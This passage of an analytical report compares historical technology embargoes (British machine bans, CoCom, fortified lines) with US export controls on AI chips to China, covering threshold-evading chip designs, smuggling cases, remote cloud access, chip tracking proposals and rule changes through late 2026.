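Car thieves went round the same barrier in its early stages. *Border Walls and Smuggling Spillovers* (Getmansky, Grossman and Wright, 2019) found a large fall in the smuggling of stolen cars from protected towns and a similar rise in towns the wall hadn't reached. Smuggling fell by a further 6 per cent for each kilometre the wall added to the smugglers' route. If that rate held, a ten-kilometre detour would cut smuggling by roughly half. A barrier can therefore work even when there is a way round it, if the detour is long enough.

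The military cases add a second condition: someone has to use the time the barrier provides. The Maginot Line gave France the weeks it needed to mobilise, but the Germans found a quick way round and the French had too few mobile troops in the right place to stop them. In Sinai the reserves were good enough to recover, but the line fell long before they arrived. At Gaza the army had thinned its forces because it trusted the fence, so few troops were behind it to use any delay it caused.

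### How far the comparison with export controls goes

Like fortified lines, export controls can be bypassed. A company can design a chip that falls just below a threshold, or a buyer can order through a third country. The leader also can't close some gaps alone. Washington needs Dutch cooperation to restrict ASML's machines, much as France needed Belgium's agreement to defend a line further north. The smuggling result suggests that officials should ask how much a detour costs the target, since one that doubles the price of a chip still limits how many the target can buy.

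The equivalent of the mobile reserve is the leader's own research, factories and ability to put new technology to use. An American government that cut research because China couldn't buy the best chips would repeat the mistake made at Gaza. The Gaza findings make that danger plausible, but they can't establish that it has happened with chips.

*The Fortification Dilemma*, a study of border control and rebel violence, argues that when fortified borders cut off rebels' foreign supplies, the rebels compensate by winning more support at home. A country that can't import chips has a similar reason to build up its own suppliers.

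The comparison is misleading about leaks. An army that gets through one gap can surround the troops guarding the rest of the line, as the Germans did in 1940, whereas a smuggled chip adds only its own computing power. If a country wants a million advanced chips and a tenth of them get past the controls, it is still 900,000 short, which would badly limit how many people and companies could use its AI models. But the 100,000 it has could be enough for one very large training run, as CSIS's estimate for 2025 suggests.

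France also had no chance to correct its mistake, because it lost within six weeks. The contest over chips has gone on for years, and the United States can change a rule far faster than France could have moved its forts when Belgium became neutral. It can loosen a rule just as fast, as it did in 2025.

Being able to change a defence helps little if nobody notices that it needs changing. Israel could have sent troops back to the Gaza border without altering the barrier. Its military intelligence had obtained Hamas's attack plan by 2022, and that July a senior officer ordered preparations for a war based on it, but nothing came of the order. Herzi Halevi, who commanded the IDF on 7 October, first heard of the plan two weeks after the war began.

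## How embargoes leak: Britain's machine ban and the Cold War

From 1695 to 1843 it was a crime to send certain machines out of Britain, and for about a century of that time Britain also tried to stop skilled workers from leaving. The United States and its allies began a similar embargo against the Soviet bloc in 1949 and kept it up until after the Cold War. Both embargoes had to stop knowledge as well as goods, and knowledge could cross a border in a drawing, a sample or somebody's memory.

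### Britain's laws and the people who got round them

Parliament began in 1695 with a law on knitting machinery, and in 1718 made enticing skilled workers abroad a crime. A 1749 law extended the offence to workers in every British and Irish manufacture. That law and others in 1774, 1781 and 1782 banned the export of a growing range of textile equipment. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws by 1799, which together also covered metalworking, clocks, glass, pottery and mining.

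The penalties were heavy. Under an Irish law of 1785, anyone who persuaded a textile worker to emigrate faced a £500 fine and a year in prison. Anyone who exported textile tools faced a £200 fine and lost the equipment. Parliament evidently thought losing a worker did more harm than losing tools, and it was mostly right.

ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who spent decades collecting English tools and samples for the French government and luring experienced workmen to France. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1824 that French manufacturers or their agents came to England, visited workshops and offered high wages. Contracts, debts and a passport system kept the workers in France, although some employers sent them back to England to fetch the latest machines and recruit more people.

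Americans advertised for British manufacturing skills. Samuel Slater was living in Derbyshire when he read in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had paid a £100 reward to an immigrant named John Hague and was supporting a society to promote manufacturing. He emigrated to New York and then moved to Rhode Island, where he built spinning machinery from memory. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, obtained the design of the power loom on a visit to Britain in 1810 and 1811. Jeremy ranks him among the Yankees who carried out some of the most effective industrial espionage in Britain's early mills. Pennsylvania valued its own new machines enough to ban their export for two years in 1788.

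British port officials had little chance of catching a man who lied about his trade. When Samuel Mearbeck reached Boston with his cutlery tools, customs officers asked whether he had sworn a false oath to leave England. He told his mother in a letter of January 1817 that he had answered with a line from the satirical poem *Hudibras*, to the effect that an oath belongs to whoever imposes it. The officers laughed and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down.

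### Machines without mechanics

In 1783 a spinning mule, a new machine that could produce very fine yarn, arrived in Philadelphia from England. Joseph Hague tried to assemble it and failed, even though he had built the city's first known spinning jenny, a simpler machine, eight or nine years earlier. Jeremy uses the episode to show that when a technology was new to a country, the machines were of little use without a mechanic who already understood them.

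The jenny had reached America much more easily, because Hague brought the knowledge with him. He sailed from Liverpool in May 1774, and British officials recorded his departure in their emigration returns. By the following March he was petitioning the Pennsylvania legislature. In April 1775 a Philadelphia magazine printed a drawing of a jenny by another builder, Christopher Tully. His machine already had several improvements on the one James Hargreaves had patented in England in 1770.

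Jeremy argues that once a country had people who could build and run the machines, it could get improvements on paper. British experts disagreed in the 1820s about whether the country's rivals had reached that stage. Henry Maudslay and other London engineers told Parliament that the French could copy the latest textile machines from drawings in encyclopaedias, which anyone could buy. Manufacturers from Manchester, Glasgow and Norfolk said that even a model wasn't enough and that a copyist needed a full-size machine. William Fairbairn, a Manchester millwright, thought the French had obtained English machines but couldn't get them to work properly.

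Jeremy suspects that Maudslay overestimated his foreign rivals, who didn't yet have the precision metal-cutting tools he had pioneered. The London engineers had also built very little textile machinery. But even if the manufacturers were right that a copyist needed a full-size machine, the ban was still vulnerable, because smuggling out one machine would be enough.

### Did Britain gain any time?

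Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, found from the records of the Board of Trade, which did much to coordinate the policy, that the policy grew more contradictory and less enforceable over time despite officials' great ingenuity. Some of the contradictions were in the laws themselves. Parliament exempted the wire-toothed cards used to comb wool because their makers needed the export trade. In 1824 it let artisans emigrate freely but kept controls on machinery for another 19 years. During those years, a machine builder from Manchester could legally move to France and build the same machines that his old employer was barred from exporting.

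A policy that officials can't fully enforce may still slow a rival, and some machines took a long time to cross the Atlantic. Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a spinning machine, in 1769, but William Pollard of Philadelphia didn't seek an American patent for his version until 1790. Pollard's machine seems to have had two pairs of rollers for drawing out the thread where Arkwright's had four, which would have seriously limited it. In 1814 Thomas Siddall took out an American patent on a power loom with a safety mechanism that a Scotsman had patented 18 years earlier.

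Factors other than the law account for some of that time. The Revolutionary War fell in the middle of the first delay. British manufacturers also kept their own secrets, and many turned strangers away and built mills with high walls and gatehouses. Many manufacturers around Philadelphia must also have been unwilling or unable to switch to the mule. In 1820, when it was no longer a secret there, nearly half of the local spindles that Jeremy could identify by type were still on jennies, and only about one in seven was on a mule. Jeremy attributes the timing to a mixture of market forces, technical difficulties and efforts to help or hinder the transfer, and he doesn't separate out the law's effect.

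Britain's ban probably delayed the spread of complicated machines by some years while few people knew how to build them, but it achieved very little after that. The spinning jenny took about five years to reach Philadelphia, hardly longer than it might have taken without any law.

### CoCom and its growing list

CoCom, the committee that ran the Western embargo, was based on an informal agreement rather than a treaty. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the total to seventeen. Their officials met in Paris to negotiate lists of technologies that no member would sell to the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecommunications, metalworking machinery and power equipment. A member could ask for an exception if it could show that an item had lost its military importance or was unlikely to reach a military user.

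Lind and Mastanduno (2025) judge in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow list. Keeping the list narrow was difficult because a country's civilian industry supports its armed forces, so whenever American officials became more afraid of the Soviet Union, they wanted to restrict more of its economy. In 1976 a Pentagon task force argued for controlling the know-how behind products as well as the products. It even saw a case for restricting ordinary commercial computers, reasoning that using them would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology.

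American politics also favoured strict controls. Presidents Carter and Reagan used export restrictions to punish Soviet behaviour, including the trial of a dissident. Members of Congress publicised sales that looked foolish in hindsight, such as Western equipment for a plant whose trucks Soviet troops used in Afghanistan. Officials were more likely to face a scandal for approving a sale than for refusing one. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that were on sale almost everywhere.

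American law put few checks on the executive branch. The National Academies point out that the Export Control Act of 1949 let it decide what went on the list, largely without public participation, and that the courts were less likely to review its choices.

A longer list gives officials more applications to check and allies more reasons to cheat. The American controls on China have grown in a similar way. A former member of the Biden administration told Lind and Mastanduno that keeping the "small yard" from spreading was a daily struggle.

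### Exceptions, spies and dummy firms

During the détente of the 1970s, CoCom's members asked for thousands of exceptions a year. As the United States sought more exceptions, its allies did too. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

The Soviet Union stole much of the technology it couldn't buy. The KGB had a department for this, Directorate T. Lind and Mastanduno date it to 1963, and Weiss dates it to 1970 in *The Farewell Dossier*. Weiss, who worked on technology policy in the American government at the time, describes a Soviet visitor to Boeing who put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples, and a Soviet farming delegation of 100 people, about a third of whom were known or suspected intelligence officers.

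Few in Washington took this seriously until 1981. That year Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated the material Directorate T collected, began working for French intelligence under the code name "Farewell". He supplied about 4,000 documents, which France shared with the United States.

The documents revealed a highly organised system for acquiring Western technology. Soviet weapons designers sent requests to a Military-Industrial Commission, which funded them and assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) reports that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved Soviet engineers about five years, by their own estimate. Another request was for an American memory-chip tester, and the engineers copied its design.

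A separate programme bought factory equipment in bulk through dishonest traders. One of them, the West German Richard Mueller, once had more than 75 firms in six countries. Over about a decade, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics, including both controlled and uncontrolled items.

Export controls could have stopped only part of this collection. About 90 per cent of the roughly 100,000 documents the Soviet Union collected each year were unclassified, and many came from scientific conferences and public databases. The collectors' success rate is also unclear. The Pentagon paper says they satisfied about a third of the Commission's requests in a year, but Weiss says Directorate T's officers fulfilled between two-thirds and three-quarters of theirs. The figures may cover different periods and sets of requests.

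Vetrov's documents also listed what Soviet industry couldn't make for itself. Weiss proposed giving the KGB what it wanted in versions designed to fail later, and he reports that faulty computer chips got into Soviet military equipment and faulty turbines into a gas pipeline. Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. Weiss calls the sabotage a great success that the Soviet side never detected, but it was his own idea, so he had reason to judge it favorably.

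### The propeller machines

The Soviet Union needed better machine tools than its own to make quiet submarine propellers. In 1981 a Soviet importer with links to the KGB approached Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*, Toshiba Machine sold four computerised milling machines, two storeys high, for $17.4 million. They could control nine axes of movement at once. The Norwegian firm Kongsberg calibrated them to make almost undetectable propellers (Bown, 2023).

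Another leak may partly explain the timing. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) suggests that the Soviet navy accepted how noisy its submarines were only after hearing it from the Walker spy ring, which had been selling it American naval secrets.

Toshiba Machine turned down a similar Soviet offer in the mid-1970s and then watched a rival benefit, according to an internal inquiry described in Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. Lind and Mastanduno identify the competitors as French firms. France excused their sales by saying that the machines were only slightly above CoCom's limits and that CoCom didn't work very well anyway. Toshiba Machine accepted the next offer because a rival's violation had made obeying the rules look pointless.

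The affair became public in 1987 and caused an uproar in Congress. Toshiba fired executives and apologised in newspaper advertisements, but it also argued that the Soviet Union already had French propeller equipment, as the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reported. If that is true, Toshiba's machines did less damage than the Pentagon claimed, and CoCom's controls were even less effective than the affair suggested.

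CSIS argues for controlling chipmaking machines partly because they are big, few in number and hard to install. The machines Toshiba Machine sold were too, but they got through because the seller helped to disguise them and nobody outside the deal exposed it for years. The ban on extreme ultraviolet machines is safer mainly because ASML can't lose a sale to a less scrupulous competitor. Toshiba Machine had lost one that way, and makers of more ordinary chipmaking equipment still could.

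### Quarrels among allies

CoCom's members had strong reasons to cooperate. Nearly all of them belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and trade with its bloc never exceeded about 10 per cent of their total trade, but they still quarrelled. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions and applied them to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. "We have been deeply wounded by a friend," said Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and one of President Reagan's closest allies. European governments told their companies to ignore the American rules and honour their contracts. The sanctions had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

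China is a far more important customer than the Soviet Union was. It is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and most of those countries have more to fear from Chinese retaliation than from the loss of an American technological lead. CoCom also has no equivalent today. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, and lets each decide what to sell. Washington therefore negotiates with one government at a time, and Chinese companies have used the gaps between announcements to stockpile chips and machines.

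Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, two export control specialists, have proposed a new CoCom to coordinate such decisions. Lind and Mastanduno oppose it because it would force countries to choose openly between the United States and China, and some might refuse. Their objection is a good one against a large organisation with a long list, but weaker against a small agreement limited to chipmaking machines, where the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan matters most. If the members of such an agreement imposed controls on the same day, they would prevent much of the stockpiling.

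### How far behind was the Soviet Union?

Two Pentagon estimates of the Soviet lag in the 1970s differ by at least five years. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon's 1985 paper put the Western lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and four to six years by 1985.

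| Source | Field | Estimated Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain, 1978 | Electronics | 2–5 years |
| Pentagon, 1985, looking back to the mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10–12 years |
| US intelligence, 1983 | Military technology in general | About 5 years |
| US intelligence, 1983 | Some areas of computing | Up to 15 years |
| Pentagon, 1985 | Microelectronics | 4–6 years |
| Roald Sagdeev, 1994 | Computers and microelectronics | 15 years |

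The figures for 1983 come from an intelligence estimate in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*. Weiss quotes Sagdeev, who had been science adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

Mountain had a reason to show that his controls were working, while a dramatic loss helped the 1985 paper's case for stricter ones. The paper attributed the loss largely to diverted Western equipment. On its figures, the Soviet Union made about 16 years of progress in microelectronics in ten years, which is hard to believe of an industry that Sagdeev later described as 15 years behind. Three years later, another Pentagon study still found a sizable American advantage in microelectronics and fast data processing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*.

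The officials may have been measuring different things. A laboratory that can make a few copies of a recent Western chip might be five years behind, while the computers in ordinary factories and ministries are 15 years behind. None of the estimates shows how large the gap would have been without CoCom.

### Access and absorption

Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union trailed mainly because it couldn't absorb the technology it obtained. Soviet managers risked missing their quotas if they stopped a production line to install something new. They had few direct links with industries that might have supplied missing parts. Managers at one chemical plant made the British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified "using both hands, three times counterclockwise". Engineers who copied a Western factory usually found that the West had moved on by the time they finished.

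American intelligence agreed with much of this. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* blames quarrels between ministries, poor maintenance and officials' fear that computers would weaken their control of information. Even the Pentagon, alarmed as it was, said in its 1985 paper that the main causes of Soviet dependence on Western technology lay in the Soviet system.

The early history of computing also shows that the CoCom embargo can't have caused all of the Soviet lag. Goodman notes in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* that Britain, West Germany, France, Sweden and the Soviet Union had all built working computers by the early 1950s. By the mid-1960s the United States had an overwhelming lead over everyone. Britain and France fell behind too, even though CoCom wasn't aimed at them.

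The embargo could still matter despite poor absorption. The economist Philip Hanson, whose study of Soviet technology imports Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it helped to delay progress. The ball-bearing machines support his conclusion. The Soviet military seems to have gained something useful when Washington relaxed the control on them, which suggests that the control had been holding it back.

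Supercomputers are an even better example. The United States barred exports of its largest computers in 1974, and the Carter administration later refused to license the sale of a Cyber 76 to Moscow, as Time reported. Directorate T never got the designs for such a machine, and Soviet engineers couldn't build one. The embargo worked together with the Soviet Union's difficulty absorbing foreign technology, since a country that could build its own supercomputer wouldn't have needed to import one.

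The embargo itself may have caused some of the absorption problem. A factory that gets a machine through a dummy firm in Austria has to manage without the training, spare parts and help with breakdowns that come with a legal contract. But Hanson's chemical plants bought their equipment openly and still struggled, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### What carries over to China

If the Cold War embargo worked mostly because of Soviet incompetence, an embargo on China should achieve less. Chinese companies have been very good at absorbing foreign technology. They built on knowledge from abroad in both solar cells and lithium-ion batteries, and now account for about 80 per cent of the world's solar cell exports and about the same share of its battery supply. Lind and Mastanduno expect the controls to weaken with time and think they may even speed up Chinese innovation.

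Their argument overlooks that the better a country absorbs imported technology, the more it loses when an embargo cuts off the supply. Denying China advanced chips could therefore harm its AI industry more in the short run than the embargo harmed Soviet computing, even if China recovers sooner.

Hanson thought CoCom caused a delay despite thousands of exceptions, so reports of smuggled AI chips don't by themselves prove that today's controls are failing. To judge that, we need to know how many chips get through and how many China would have bought without the controls. A leaky embargo will probably cause a shorter delay against a country that is better at making its own replacements.

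The technology has become harder to copy, which favours the embargo. Soviet engineers copied Western chips so faithfully that they once kept the American part number. The Pentagon paper predicted in 1985 that copying would soon become much harder, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and master every step of the manufacturing process. Today's AI chips have billions of components, and making them requires some of the world's most advanced equipment. A manufacturer in the 1820s who smuggled out one good spinning machine could use it as a pattern for a hundred more, but a smuggled Nvidia chip is of little use as a pattern, so it adds only its own computing power.

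## How AI chip controls are evaded and revised

The harm from a gap in the chip controls depends on how many chips get through and how long it stays open. Chinese companies have found several ways around the American controls since October 2022. BIS responded to some within months. Another, renting chips in other countries, was public knowledge by early 2023 but stayed open until November 2026.

| Route | In use or discovered | Answer | Time between |
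|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 chips | November 2022 | October 2023 | 11 months |
| Sales to Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad | October 2022 | November 2023 | 13 months |
| H20 chip | Early 2024 | April 2025 | Just over a year |
| Orders placed with foreign chip factories | October 2024 | January 2025 | 3 months |
| Renting chips abroad | Early 2023 | November 2026 | More than 3½ years |
| Smuggling | 2023 | Already illegal; tracking bill pending in December 2026 | – |

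*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how Chinese companies also stockpiled Nvidia's A100 while it was still legal, and stockpiled chips again whenever they expected a new restriction.

### Chips designed to fit the rules

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 for speed and could also exchange 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. BIS calculated the speed score by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip could do per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it was working on. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so the multiplication puts them on a common scale. The rule covered the exchange of data because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together.

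The A100 met both tests. It could do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering China the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second with other chips. In 2023 Nvidia did the same with its newer chip, the H100. The version for China, the H800, scored about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but was legal because its connections to other chips were slower.

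The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The licence requirement no longer depended on a chip's connections to other chips. Any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence, and a chip with a lower score could need one too if it had a high "performance density", which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a company could have sold small chips that each fell under the limit and let the buyer combine them. By then the H800 had been on sale for about seven months. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

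Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, did 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That gave it a score of 2,368, and the nearest limit for a chip of its density was 2,400.

The H20 was slow at arithmetic, but it had plenty of fast memory, which the rule didn't measure. A chip reads a model's parameters from memory for each word or part of a word it produces, so memory speed often limits how quickly a model can answer. The H20 could read 4,000 gigabytes a second and the H100 about 3,350. At those speeds, the H20 could read the parameters of a 70-gigabyte model 57 times a second, compared with 48 for the H100. China could therefore legally buy a chip that was very good for running models, though poor for training them.

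In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory sold separately from chips, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). For the next four months a Chinese company couldn't import the memory by itself but could still import it attached to Nvidia's H20 chip. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory or connection speeds.

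A Chinese company can also design its own chip and have a factory abroad make it. In October 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which had been barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. Another Chinese designer had apparently placed the order. In January 2025, BIS told factories to presume that an advanced chip was a controlled AI chip unless they could show otherwise or the designer had approval. The November 2026 rule leaves factories fewer ways to rebut that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster.

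### Why fixed numbers age

The United States had already tried to control computer exports with numerical limits in the 1990s. From January 1996, American companies could sell a computer without a licence to a civilian buyer in China, Russia and about fifty other countries if it performed fewer than 7,000 million theoretical operations a second, or fewer than 2,000 million if the buyer was military. After American computers turned up at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Congress required companies to give notice of any sale above the 2,000 million threshold, and gave itself 180 days to consider each proposal to raise that threshold.

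Ordinary computers soon reached the export limit on computing speed. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as a personal computer that the American government classed as a weapon. By January 2002 the government had raised the limit to 190,000 million theoretical operations per second, 95 times the limit for military buyers six years earlier. A limit on single machines also didn't stop buyers from linking many cheap computers together.

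The AI chip rules have had a mild version of the same problem. The October 2023 limit caught the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, and Nvidia released a slightly slower one for China. But the supercomputer limits collapsed because the machines used mass-market processors that anyone could buy. Only a few companies can make the best AI chips, so the United States can keep a limit on them for longer, until Chinese factories produce enough chips above it.

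Even a limit that tightens as chips improve can become less effective, because speed may stop being the best measure of a chip's usefulness. The H20 became more valuable as AI companies used more of their computing to run models. Gupta and colleagues add that better software can get more work out of a chip without changing its specifications.

### How many chips are smuggled?

Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, finds a pattern of shell companies and false paperwork across four federal cases since 2025. In one of the best documented, a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty over a scheme involving about $160 million of Nvidia chips, some of which workers had relabelled with an invented brand name. In a Florida case, prosecutors alleged that a supposed property company had sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

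Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators catch. To estimate the rest, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports. One explanation for the $3.2 billion gap is that smugglers hid the destination from Malaysia but declared the servers on arrival in China, where importing them is legal. Countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six.

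*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a larger estimate, that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in those two years. At roughly $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $3.2 billion would buy about 80,000 chips. The two figures are therefore compatible only if Malaysia accounts for a minority of the trade or the customs records miss a lot of it.

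*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to look for the buyers and middlemen of restricted AI chips. These sources are better for identifying who gets the chips than for estimating how many they get. The routes Kondi identified include purchases by Chinese universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

Nvidia played down smuggling for a long time. It called the problem "a drop in the bucket" when banned B300 chips turned up in the network of state-owned China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is defensible when measured against Nvidia's worldwide sales, because 450,000 chips would be about 3 per cent of the stock that CSIS estimated for the United States at the end of 2025. But they would be about a tenth of CSIS's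 estimate for China, and probably a larger share of China's computing power, since smugglers have little reason to smuggle slow chips.

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also said that no company could stop smuggling alone.

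The government's part of that work falls mainly to BIS. Its entire budget, which covered everything from reviewing licences to inspecting buyers abroad, was about $191 million a year in 2024 and 2025, not much more than the value of the chips in the Houston case.

### Tracking the chips

Once a chip leaves the United States, officials have little way of knowing where it is. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls assume someone can check who is using a chip and notice if it moves through a third country, but provide no means of doing either.

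One proposal would check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal from a computer whose location is known. Data travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds for the round trip must come from within 1,000 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a computer there, and a smuggler couldn't shorten that time. The method can't give an exact address, and a slow reply may only mean a bad connection. The chip also has to prove its identity, or a smuggler could leave another machine in Singapore to reply in its place.

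The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to have a way to check where their chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' lobby, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says the company's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which reports his account, notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing. Nvidia has since introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool to help detect smuggling, so at least part of the technology exists.

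The bill may turn out weaker than its supporters hope. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several methods. One is "periodic" inspection, which a company might know about in advance, giving it time to move chips in or out.

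Congress seemed close to acting by early December. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On 8 December the House's annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other bills restricting exports of chips and chipmaking machines (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

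### Renting chips abroad

Tracking chips wouldn't stop a Chinese company from using them remotely in a place where they are allowed to be. A developer in Beijing can rent a few thousand Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, send its code and data over the internet, train a model there and download the result, without the chips ever entering China. Gupta and colleagues note that by 2023 the *Financial Times* had found two Chinese AI companies under American sanctions, iFlytek and SenseTime, using A100s through a cloud company.

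Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). American authorities also suspect Megaspeed of smuggling chips into China, but the company says it has complied with all export rules.

BIS came close to restricting this business at the end of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for trusted countries and companies. Exporters would have had to comply with most of it from 15 May 2025, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It took 18 months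 to issue a replacement. In that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

When BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, exporters were also unsure whether an older licence requirement still applied. Since November 2023, they had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* explains that the diffusion rule had moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, to another part of the regulations. BIS did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026).

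The replacement came out on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. It formally rescinds most of the diffusion rule and adds two controls. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the customer is an American company and the exporter reports the sale. They also need a licence to send them to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

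BIS defines "significant" as a combined speed score of more than 12 million, which is about 760 H100s. The score covers all the chips that a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, makes available to such companies. As chips get faster, the limit will allow fewer of them without BIS having to revise it. A Chinese company could still rent several hundred chips in each of many separate data centres. That would be awkward for training a large model, because the chips must communicate constantly, but much less of a problem for answering users' questions.

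Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". An exception covers the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. The exception could be hard to police because the same chips can also train language models.

The countries that host the data centres may lose investment. The Korean article *US Takes Aim at Southeast Asian Data Centres* (Park, 2026) reports that Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asia. A few days before the rule came out, Malaysia said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of powerful chips.

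The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, not to BIS itself. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before. Treasury and Commerce, which oversees BIS, had already disagreed about Megaspeed, and more money for BIS wouldn't have settled that disagreement. According to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List, but Commerce had the decision and didn't add it.

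### Controls traded away

Washington has removed some barriers itself. In July 2025, three months after requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, the Trump administration said it would grant them, and in August it announced that the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue. But China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

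That autumn the United States also suspended a rule on subsidiaries. Companies on the Entity List could buy through unlisted affiliates until September 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in October, a BIS notice (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) suspended the new rule until 9 November 2026, unless BIS extended the suspension. The rule had been in force for about six weeks. In return, China suspended its own new controls on rare earths.

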